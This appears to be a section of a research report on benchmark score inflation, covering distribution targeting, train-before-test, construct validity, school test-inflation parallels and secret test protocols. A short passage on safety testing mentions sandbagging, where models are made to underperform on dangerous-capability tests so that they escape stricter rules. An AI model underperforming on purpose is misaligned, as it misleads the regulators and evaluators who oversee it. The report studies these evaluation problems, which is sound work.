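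Thankaraj and colleagues also found that similarity between gradients detected specialised training better than similarity between embeddings, though imperfectly. A training example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. Two problems with quite different wording may push the parameters in nearly the same direction, because a model has to change in similar ways to solve them. The method requires access to the model's parameters and the suspect data. Outsiders often have the parameters of an open-weight model but seldom the data, and for a closed model they have neither.

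The researchers controlled the training of the models in their experiments. They also audited 46 open-weight models from other developers and report similar patterns, though comparisons between released models have to allow for many other differences in training.

### Two kinds of held-out set

The two studies seem to contradict each other about held-out data because their held-out sets are built differently. In the MuSR experiments, the gains carried over almost fully to held-out items, so a held-out set would not have revealed inflation. Thankaraj and colleagues, however, use a held-out set to detect it.

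Spiesberger and colleagues split one benchmark at random. Both halves come from the same distribution D, so they share a format, a style and often the software that generated them. Anything a model learns about D in general helps on both halves, and only what it remembers about individual items produces a difference between them. Thankaraj and colleagues use what this report calls a control benchmark, a held-out set matched to the benchmark by capability. The Inflation Score can detect targeting only if that set differs from the benchmark in the features that the synthetic data imitates. If the set were a random half of the benchmark, results on both halves would rise together and the Inflation Score would stay near zero.

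The results that Spiesberger and colleagues published are detailed enough to calculate both kinds of gap for the same models. In the table below, the middle column compares the two halves of the benchmark after training. The last column takes the rise in accuracy on the unseen half and subtracts the rise on the control, in the manner of the Inflation Score:

| Training data | Seen half minus unseen half | Rise on unseen half minus rise on control |
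|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 0.6 points | 21.9 points |
| MuSR, new stories from the same trees | −0.4 | 19.2 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 1.5 | −4.5 |

Assuming the scores are independent, the margins of error in the last column are about 12 points for MuSR, 14 for MBPP and 6 for ZebraLogic. Only the MuSR rows and the row for exact copies of ZebraLogic are clearly above zero. In both MuSR rows, comparing the two halves reveals no gap, but comparing with the control reveals a gap of about 20 points.

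That gap is only as informative as the control. TrueDetective was so hard for Olmo that almost any improvement on MuSR would have looked like a failure to transfer. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, and nobody would expect practice at logic puzzles to help much with those. HumanEval is the best match of the three because it asks for short Python functions, like MBPP, and the semantic duplicates produced no sign of inflation there. But a control can also be too similar. If HumanEval shares MBPP's template as well as its subject, a model could improve on both without improving at most of the programming that users care about.

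The studies also seem to differ on the effect of surface changes, and distance from the benchmark probably matters here too. Olmo learned as much from rewritten murder mysteries as from the originals, yet the models in the other study struggled when GSM8K problems were given a new setting. Spiesberger and colleagues made their new mysteries with the same prompts and example stories used to create MuSR, so the details changed but the style did not. Factory-GSM changes the usual setting of GSM8K problems. A model could handle many new stories in a familiar style and still depend on that style.

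## Do models differ in ability or in preparation for the test?

If one developer targets a benchmark and another doesn't, the first developer's model may score higher even if the two are equally able. This seems to have happened often among open models. On two leading benchmarks, newer models scored much higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, but the lead disappeared once every model had the same practice. Equal practice makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show how well any model would do outside the benchmark.

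### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task, such as rewriting ordinary training text as questions and answers. Moving the cutoff two months either way gave similar results.

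Newer models also tend to train on more data, which raises scores by itself, so a fair comparison has to hold computing power constant. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Llama 2's largest model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its C is about 8.4 × 10²³. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its C is about 7.2 × 10²³. The two values are close, although the Llama 2 model has almost nine times as many parameters.

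The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. Models below a certain level of compute do no better than guessing, so the second factor stays at zero until log C passes the threshold c. Above that threshold, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The term ε is random noise.

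The equation explained over 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate of θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models, which means they briefly trained them further on a narrower set of data. For MMLU, each model trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets. For GSM8K, each trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Afterwards, the newer models had no statistically significant lead on either test. Many older models had improved from guessing level to well above it, while newer ones gained little, as one would expect if they had already trained on similar material.

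A second analysis estimated the part of the lead that practice doesn't explain at −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is compatible with a real lead of up to about six points, but not with one of 19.

The fine-tuning also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at the level of guessing. Afterward, all three families improved with compute along nearly the same line. An additional 36 chat models showed the same pattern as the base models, though the newer chat models had a smaller initial lead.

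### Practice or memorised answers?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether practice could produce a lead of this kind by fine-tuning older models on the same practice data and comparing them with the originals. The fine-tuned models' lead was slightly larger than that of the newer models in the main comparison. It disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned both groups further.

They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones, using only compute and accuracy. On GSM8K it was right 73.9% of the time. When the older models had been fine-tuned, it was right 52.5% of the time, little better than chance.

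A second check of what the newer models had learned used ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators usually score both benchmarks without showing the model the answer options. In this method, called cloze scoring, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question and counts the most likely option as the model's answer. In MMLU's format, by contrast, the model sees four lettered options and chooses one.

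With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Cloze scoring also removed their lead on MMLU itself. Newer models therefore seem to have done better on MMLU largely because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more.

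This is evidence against contamination as the main cause. A model that had memorised the answers to ARC should do well on it in either format. Leaked copies that included lettered options might help in only one format, but all three benchmarks would have to have leaked that way. Fine-tuning on questions from MMLU's practice set also removed the lead on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag, so the models didn't need practice with those particular tests.

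Newer models also led on GPQA and MuSR, and equal fine-tuning removed the lead there too. The maintainers of a well-known leaderboard for open models had chosen both benchmarks partly because contamination was unlikely, since GPQA restricts access to its questions and MuSR was new at the time.

On two harder tests, newer models kept a statistically significant lead after fine-tuning. The lead shrank by 19% on MMLU Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. It may have persisted partly because the practice data didn't match these tests well. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead that remained after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Newer models may also have been somewhat better at difficult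 problems.

The evidence that the lead came from familiarity is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. On MMLU, changing the scoring method removed the lead without any training. On GSM8K, the older models caught up only after training on 600,000 worked problems, which could have taught them some mathematics as well as the style of the test. The newer models may therefore have been better at school mathematics to begin with, in which case the result shows that this advantage was easy to copy.

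### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that evaluators should prepare every model equally for the test task, a method called train-before-test, instead of trying to detect or forbid training on it. They compare such training to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. Train-before-test can correct a comparison between models whether or not their original training was fair.

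The largest trial of the method comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. For each benchmark, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take the benchmark's training examples, of which there must be at least 1,000, and set some aside for validation.
2. Fine-tune each model on the remaining examples for five passes, separately at three learning rates (settings for how strongly each example changes the model).
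3. Keep the version that does best on the validation examples.
4. Score that version on the test set, and rank the models.

With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this produced 1,464 fine-tuned versions. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether different benchmarks would now rank the models more alike. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

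τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings score 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1. The average score across pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 when the researchers tested the models without preparation and 0.76 after equal preparation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before preparation and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes involved outliers such as NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

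Evaluators often use a milder form of preparation, which is to include a few solved examples in the prompt. With five examples, the average τ was 0.61, so this closed less than half of the gap.

Fine-tuning might create this agreement by making all the models more alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. Base models' rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed closely with their benchmark rankings afterward (average τ of 0.78), so the order largely existed before fine-tuning. The average τ was only 0.51 for models that had already learned to follow instructions, probably because that training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

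### Why agreement between rankings matters

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores mean little by themselves, as long as its ranking of models holds on other datasets. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks, because accuracies seldom carry over from one dataset to another. On this view, unequal preparation is a serious problem for language models because it distorts rankings, the one result that used to be reliable. Train-before-test partly restores that reliability.

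But much of the restored agreement comes from comparing large models with small ones. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement was lower:

| Models compared | τ without preparation | τ after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
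| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Preparation helped in every group. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, however, two benchmarks agreed on the order of only about 64% of model pairs (τ = 0.28), compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Zhang and colleagues expected this drop, because a model's potential depends heavily on the compute used to train it, and models of similar size differ less in compute. The drop still makes the method less useful for choosing a model, because people often have a size in mind already.

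Some disagreement between rankings is also worth keeping. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) grouped head-to-head model comparisons by language and task type and fitted a ranking to each group. These rankings predicted winners more decisively than rankings fitted to random groups. So the best model for creative writing in Portuguese may really differ from the best for technical questions in Turkish, and a single ranking would hide that.

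Another weakness of overall rankings, according to Hardt's essay, is that adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. The more varied the tasks a benchmark combines, the more sensitive its ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

### Practising on the test questions without the answers

Many benchmarks have no training set, including AIME, a mathematics competition often used to test reasoning. MMLU has practice questions, but they deal mostly with reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) therefore propose a version of train-before-test that needs only one solved example. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

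In the first stage, the model practises on the single solved example until it learns what an answer should look like. In the second, it practises on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. It answers each question 32 times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. If 20 of the 32 attempts end in 48, training rewards those 20, whether or not 48 is right. The evaluator then scores the model in the usual way.

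The model receives almost no information about which answers are correct. It mainly becomes more consistent in giving the answers it already tended to give. It is therefore more plausible here than in the GSM8K experiment that any improvement comes from ability the model already had. The second stage could still teach the model something new, because becoming more reliable on easy problems may help it with harder ones.

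Wang and Heckel used this method to re-examine claims about reasoning. Several research groups had further trained the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-Math and reported large improvements in mathematics. In the published results, the further-trained versions scored an average of 27.07 points higher than the base model. After all the models had gone through the two-stage preparation, this gap almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the further-trained versions. Results were similar for a smaller Qwen model and across four sets of competition problems.

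The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were an exception and kept their lead. They had learned by imitating the answers of a much stronger model, a process called distillation. Wang and Heckel suggest that this can add reasoning ability that practice on the test doesn't supply. The exception also shows that the evaluation method doesn't make all models equal.

One Llama base model scored 0.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while an improved version scored 50.0%. After preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the improved version's lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. Since the base model could reach 40.5% after preparation, its original score probably reflects trouble with the task's format more than a lack of mathematical knowledge.

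The gap narrowed mostly because the base model gained so much from preparation. The improved version also scored 3.7 points lower after preparation than in its original paper. Wang and Heckel took the unprepared scores from earlier publications, which may have used different test settings, and this could explain a small part of the narrowing.

Since the models practise on the test questions, they might also overfit to them. To check, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 at random, let models practise on 250 problems and tested them on the other 250. Accuracy on the two halves was nearly the same, so the models can't have overfitted much to individual questions. As in the experiments with murder mysteries, though, a random split can't show whether the gains extend beyond the benchmark.

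### When lack of practice hides ability

Unequal preparation can also make a model look worse than it is. Evaluators are most likely to underestimate a model on specialised tests, for which few developers prepare.

Wang and Heckel tried their method on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which a model diagnoses patients from their history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. Preparation raised the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-1B from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a model adapted for medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reached about the accuracy that doctors had achieved in an earlier study.

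The result shows that the models' low initial scores were a poor guide to what they could do with a little adaptation. It doesn't mean that a hospital could use these models as they are. The prepared models were tested on the same cases they had practised on, and they received all the information at once, whereas a doctor has to decide which examinations to order. Wang and Heckel did not try the version of the benchmark in which the model must ask for information.

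The first stage was essential here. When a general-purpose Qwen model skipped it, the model's most common answers were too poor to learn from, and it ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, with an accuracy of 25%.

Lack of practice may also explain some apparently sudden jumps in ability. Such jumps, which researchers call emergence, make it hard to predict from small models what larger ones will do. On MMLU, older models did no better than guessing until training compute reached about 10²² operations, roughly the level of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 64,000 practice questions, accuracy began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the level of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before this practice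 and 95% after it. Even the small models could apparently learn to do the task, but testing them without practice did not reveal this.

### What equal preparation leaves out

Train-before-test replaces the developer's unknown choice of training data with the evaluator's choice, which can also affect scores a great deal. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection, not far below the 19-point lead that train-before-test had removed on GSM8K. Even if every model trains on the same collection, that collection may suit some models better than others. Results from the two-stage method varied much less, by under a point, when the researchers changed the single solved example.

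Preparing the models also takes far more computing time than testing them. The study of 56 models used about 10,000 GPU hours for fine-tuning and 400 for testing. In Wang and Heckel's comparison on GSM8K, fine-tuning and testing one small model took 32 times as long as testing alone, and their method took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if rankings agreed better. This argument is convincing mainly for models that differ widely in compute.

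An evaluator also has to be able to train the model, and some companies that sell access to closed models make this difficult or impossible. Zhang and colleagues say the provider is then at fault. That may be so, but outsiders still can't apply the method to some of the models whose scores attract the most attention.

Even when the method works, it measures a model's potential, which may not be what a user needs. Suppose two models score 78% and 40% on a test, and both score 80% after fine-tuning. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own work could reasonably choose either, perhaps the cheaper one. Someone who wants to use a model without adapting it should choose the first. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting results with and without preparation.

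Models with equal scores can also differ in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost the same headline scores. The differences that mattered for choosing between them, in convenience and in behavior over long tasks, became clear through use. Fine-tuning both models on the benchmarks would not have revealed these differences.

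Equal preparation makes the transfer gap more similar across models but does not shrink it. Fine-tuning the models toward the benchmark distribution may even move their scores further from their accuracy on the target domain. Equal preparation therefore helps rank models, but it does not help predict how often any of them will be right in ordinary use.

### Does the result hold for models of late 2026?

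These experiments used older or smaller models than today's leading ones. The newest of the 56 models in the first study date from mid-2024. Zhang and colleagues used models released before 2025 with at most 14 billion parameters, and Wang and Heckel used small open models. The results make it reasonable to suspect unequal preparation among current models, but they don't measure how large its effect is.

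Developers are still interested in matching their training data to tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A small classifier learns to recognise the best matches, and by default only the highest-scoring 10% of the text goes into training. A model trained this way has been prepared for the test from the start, even if its developer never adds exam-style questions.

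However, more preparation overall doesn't necessarily distort rankings more. Practice brings diminishing returns. In the first study, for example, fine-tuning added little to the newer models' scores. If all the leading developers now prepare thoroughly for the same well-known benchmarks, preparation may explain little of the difference between their models on those tests. The distortion would then be greatest on less common benchmarks that only some developers prepared for.

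The findings also don't suggest that recent progress in AI is mostly test preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer and older models trained with equal compute. They also found that models trained with more compute still did better after all the models had been trained for the test. Today's leading models were trained with far more compute than any in that study. They may also benefit from training methods that add lasting ability, as distillation seems to have done for the DeepSeek models.

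Applying the method to current models would be harder, because many important tests now involve long tasks in software or at a command line. Practice for these requires whole working environments instead of lists of questions. Wang and Heckel's majority vote also doesn't suit programming, since two correct programs can look different, and agreement between attempts is weak evidence that any of them works. Researchers with enough computing power could still run such a study on large open-weight models, but for many closed models they would need the developer's help.

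## When is training toward a benchmark's distribution legitimate?

Training toward a benchmark is a legitimate way to build a model, but the resulting score can mislead people, depending on what they use it to decide. People who disagree about the practice often have different uses for the score in mind.

### Training for the tasks people want done

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training for the test task as acceptable, or at least as something evaluators have to put up with. A base model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, but people want it to answer questions and solve problems. Much of a developer's work goes into getting it to do this, and it would be strange to forbid developers from using what they know about those tasks. Older benchmarks even encouraged it. GSM8K came with training problems, and anyone who used them was training toward D.

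A rule against targeting would also be hard to write, because it would have to specify how different a school mathematics problem must be from GSM8K before a developer may train on it. Buying textbooks would presumably be allowed, and asking a model for ten variations on every GSM8K training problem would not, but a lot of training data falls in between. Outsiders couldn't enforce the rule either, since most companies don't publish their data.

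These are good reasons not to treat targeting as misconduct, but they don't show that a score means the same thing after targeting as before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves think the practice distorts comparisons so much that evaluators should train every model for the test.

### Covering every common task

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a more ambitious defence of targeting as an objection to their own work. They suggest that developers may no longer need models that generalise far beyond their training, because they can include all common tasks in the training data. It would then matter little if a gain didn't transfer, since the developer could train for the next task as well.

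In the invented example with ten problem types, training on two of them left accuracy on T at 59.6%. If training on seven more types worked equally well, accuracy would be 90% on nine types and 52% on the tenth. Accuracy on T would rise to 86.2%, and the transfer gap would shrink from 30.4 points to 3.8. This could happen without the model getting any better at unfamiliar problems, because far fewer of the problems in T would be unfamiliar to it.

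AI companies are spending heavily on something like this. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people about the market for reinforcement learning environments. In these software settings, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Suppliers build copies of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal, and a typical task might be to make a table of revenue by region. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

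The interviews also suggest some limits. A lab researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful, and practice on a bad copy of a program may not prepare a model for the real one. A founder said that labs favour work that is both valuable and quantifiable, so work that is hard to grade may get less coverage.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the objection valid but give two replies. First, developers who do this should disclose that they have departed from the usual assumptions about training and test data. Second, a model that interpolates perfectly between known examples may still be less useful in practice than one that can handle new kinds of problem. How much this matters depends on the work. An office might tolerate a model that fails on one unusual task in twenty if someone checks the results, but not if the failures are serious and hard to notice. The defence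 also requires evidence that the training covered the common tasks, and a high score on one benchmark is evidence about only a small part of them.

### A benchmark as a stand-in for a wider ability

Most people who quote a mathematics benchmark don't care about its particular problems. They treat the score as a measure of something wider, such as mathematical ability. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence and theory justify such a reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view from educational testing that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. They write the inference as

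M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the conclusion. A researcher should state the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. If the conclusion is that a model is good at school mathematics, one assumption is that the test problems adequately represent the subject (content validity). Another is that the model would do about as well on other reasonable tests of it (external validity).

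Training toward a benchmark's distribution can make these assumptions false even if the measurement remains correct. A model that has practised on 100,000 discount problems may solve them very well, but its success is much weaker evidence that it can do geometry.

### How schools raise test scores

Schools have had this problem for decades. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, proposed a classification of the ways teachers prepare pupils for important tests. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, explains which of them produce real learning. The last column of this table gives the nearest equivalents in AI, which Koretz does not discuss:

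| What teachers do | Effect | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more time teaching | Real learning, at least up to a point | More training |
| Work harder or find better ways to teach | Real learning, at least up to a point | Better data and training methods |
| Reallocate time within a subject toward tested material | Can inflate scores if other important material loses out | More training data on the benchmark's topics |
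| Coach pupils on the test's format, scoring or incidental details | Usually inflates scores or wastes time | Practice with the benchmark's templates and answer format |
| Cheat | Inflates scores | Training on the test answers |

Koretz describes a test as a combination of performance elements, meaning everything that affects the score, from knowledge of fractions to skill with multiple-choice questions. Each element has a test weight, which is its influence on the score, and an inference weight, which is its importance for the conclusion. In the simplest case, where the score and the target are both weighted averages, training widens the transfer gap by

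Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) · Δpᵢ,

where wᵢ is the test weight of element i, vᵢ its inference weight and Δpᵢ the improvement on it. In the ten-type example, the two benchmark types each have a test weight of 0.5 and an inference weight of 0.1, and they improve by 40 points. This adds 2 × 0.4 × 40 = 32 points to the gap. The other eight types have a test weight of zero and improve by 2 points, which takes away 8 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. The result is the 30.4-point gap calculated earlier.

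This is inflation by reallocation, which can happen without exaggerating any individual skill. The model can solve 90% of problems of the two benchmark types. Coaching, by contrast, can make a pupil look better at a skill than they are. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested memorising common side ratios of right-angled triangles, such as 3:4:5. A pupil who did so could answer some questions on Pythagoras' theorem without understanding it.

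Koretz told Education Week (2008) that preparation can inflate scores only if the test is somewhat predictable. Many tests are. Over five years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics test included 12 questions on a standard about applying percentages. In eleven of them, pupils had to multiply a given number by a given percentage, and in some cases add the result to the original number or subtract it. A language model asked to write more questions in that style would probably copy the pattern, and a model trained on those questions might never learn to work out a percentage change.

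The resulting inflation can be large. In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding and punishing schools based on their results on a new state test. The legislature required the test to reflect the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with lower stakes. Within two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. The shared frameworks make it unlikely that differences between the tests explain a gap this large, though Koretz grants that such differences can cause discrepancies.

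Educators sometimes defend teaching to the test by saying that the test covers important material. Koretz heard this from a school principal and called it nonsense in Education Week (2008): "Alignment is just reallocation by another name." *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) likewise argues that matching a test to the curriculum does not prevent score inflation. The same reply applies to developers who point out that a benchmark's tasks are useful. That is a good reason to train on those tasks, but it does not show how well a model performs on useful tasks the benchmark leaves out.

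### Where the comparison with schools fails

A school has a fixed number of hours, so extra time on tested material usually leaves less time for other material. A developer can often add a billion tokens of practice problems and keep the rest of the training data. The transfer gap may still grow, because the model can improve more on the benchmark than on other tasks, but it need not get worse at anything. The objection to this training is therefore much milder than the objection to a school that stops teaching geometry.

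Developers can also cover far more of a subject than a school class can. Koretz traces score inflation to tests that sample a subject sparsely and predictably, and no class has time to practise everything the test might have included. An AI company with enough environments might train a model on nearly everything that a test of a limited area, such as office software, could include.

Practice with a test's format is also more defensible for models than for pupils. Koretz accepts such coaching when a format is so unusual that it would unfairly lower scores. He considers this rare, but it seems to be common among base models. The Llama base model mentioned earlier could solve almost no competition problems until it had practised, so its score before practice was probably more misleading than its score afterward.

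Schools are easier to check in one respect, because teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for NAEP, whereas developers have a reason to prepare for any public AI benchmark that attracts attention. But AI evaluators can copy every model and give all the copies the same extra training, which school inspectors can't do with pupils.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, has an objection to training toward a benchmark's distribution that would apply even if every gain transferred. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about his theory, explains that he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which takes into account the system's prior knowledge and experience, the range of tasks and how difficult it is to generalise to them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, argues that unlimited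 training data lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well a system generalises. It calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

Suppose two models start with the same knowledge and both reach 90% on D and on T, one after a thousand practice problems and the other after ten million. Neither has a transfer gap, so both scores are good evidence of performance on the target domain. But by Chollet's definition, the first model is far more intelligent because it needed much less practice to reach the same skill. Training on every common task doesn't answer this objection, because that would be the clearest case of gaining skill through extensive practice rather than efficient learning.

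The distinction hardly matters for known tasks, just as few clients ask how many practice exercises their accountant needed. It matters more when a new law or scientific problem creates tasks for which nobody could have built training environments. The dialogue also expresses doubt that intelligence, in the everyday sense, is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. Efficiency is also hard to measure, because an evaluator has to know what a model had already learned and how much it had practised, and developers seldom disclose either.

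### One score, several uses

Defenders of targeting mostly argue about what developers should build, while critics argue about what a score proves, so they can agree on the facts about a model and still disagree about its score. For example, the invented model scores 90% on the benchmark and 59.6% on T, while a rival that had no special training and solves 60% of every type would score 60% on both.

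A company that only needs the two benchmark types solved benefits from the extra training and should choose the targeted model. It still has to check that the benchmark measures what matters in its work, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call consequential validity. Their example is WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark where the machine learning model GraphCast beat a leading operational forecasting system on several measures. But the standard measures often penalise errors about storms too lightly, and GraphCast doesn't provide the uncertainty estimates that energy planners need. Real input data may also be noisier than the benchmark's.

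Training toward a benchmark distorts model rankings when developers do it unequally. The targeted model leads its rival by 30 points on the benchmark but trails by 0.4 on the target domain. Koretz makes a similar point about teachers. Uniform score inflation wouldn't bias comparisons between them, but his research indicates that inflation varies systematically with the characteristics of pupils and schools. Among AI developers, it presumably varies with how much each one cares about a particular benchmark. Equal preparation tries to correct for this.

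Claims about general ability need the strongest assumptions. The claim that the targeted model solves 90% of problems in the target domain is wrong by 30 points. The size of the error in a claim about "reasoning" is hard to establish, because there is no agreed list of the problems that count. Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest checking whether scores correlate with tests of related abilities (convergent validity) and not with tests of unrelated ones (discriminant validity). Targeting can distort both correlations. Narrow practice may raise scores on one test without raising them on closely related tests, and practice with multiple-choice questions may raise scores on tests of quite different subjects together.

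Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that benchmarks are best suited to specific, well-defined problems. They find it ironic that DARPA adopted benchmarks to get away from grand claims about general intelligence, yet benchmarks are now used to support such claims. A developer who targets a benchmark and then advertises general ability based on the score misleads people, even if the training data contained no test items. Dismissing the gains altogether would also be a mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against dismissing the gains in their own results, which they consider partly shallow but not illusory.

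### Two opposite errors in safety testing

Regulators are also beginning to rely on benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental to deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Training toward such a test's distribution can make the test better or worse, depending on whether it measures a dangerous ability or good behaviour.

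A low score on a test for a dangerous ability may mean only that the model was unprepared. The evidence for this risk is indirect and comes from ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU, on which many older models did no better than guessing until they were fine-tuned. Suppose a model scores 25% on a four-option test of hacking knowledge, which is chance, and 60% after a day of training on similar questions. If criminals could give the model the same training, a regulator needs to know the 60% figure. Whether the training revealed the knowledge or taught it matters little here, though it would matter a great deal in a ranking. Evaluators should therefore prepare a model for this kind of test at least as thoroughly as a plausible misuser would.

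Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, can cause the same error. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that developers can program models to do badly on tests. A company has a motive to do this if a high score would subject its model to stricter rules.

A high score on a test of good behaviour can be falsely reassuring if the developer trained toward the test. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 100,000 harmful requests worded like those in a benchmark, and the model then refuses 99% of the held-out ones. That figure may be accurate for requests of that kind, but people who want harmful help will reword a request until something works, so real misuse shifts toward whatever the training missed. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, a tenth of them take an unfamiliar form, and the model complies with half of those, it will give 500 harmful answers a day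 that no one could have predicted from the benchmark score.

A safety score can also rise without any specific improvement in safety. Eriksson and colleagues point to evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so developers could present general capability gains as safety progress, a practice called "safetywashing". Such a benchmark lacks discriminant validity, and a regulator who relied on it might approve a model mainly for being more capable.

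## Does a secret or newly written test solve the problem?

An evaluator who distrusts a public benchmark can use secret questions, write new ones after the developer has finished the model, or replace the questions regularly. Each protocol makes contamination much harder, and using a test only once also rules out test-set reuse. But none stops distribution targeting if developers know the test's format and topics. For example, official scores on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests come from secret puzzles, yet the organisation that runs the tests believes that some leading models have overfitted to them.

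### What each protocol stops

The table shows what can still inflate a score under each protocol:

| Protocol | Contamination | Test-set reuse | Distribution targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Only if questions leak | Yes, if developers receive repeated scores | Yes |
| Questions written after the model is finished | No | No, if the developer enters only one model | Yes |
| Questions replaced regularly | Only through questions older than the model | Yes, until the next batch | Yes, if new questions resemble old ones |

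Writing the test questions after training ends gives the strongest guarantee that the model does not depend on them, because they did not exist while it was being trained. Miller's standard error is then valid even if nobody outside the company knows what the training data contained.

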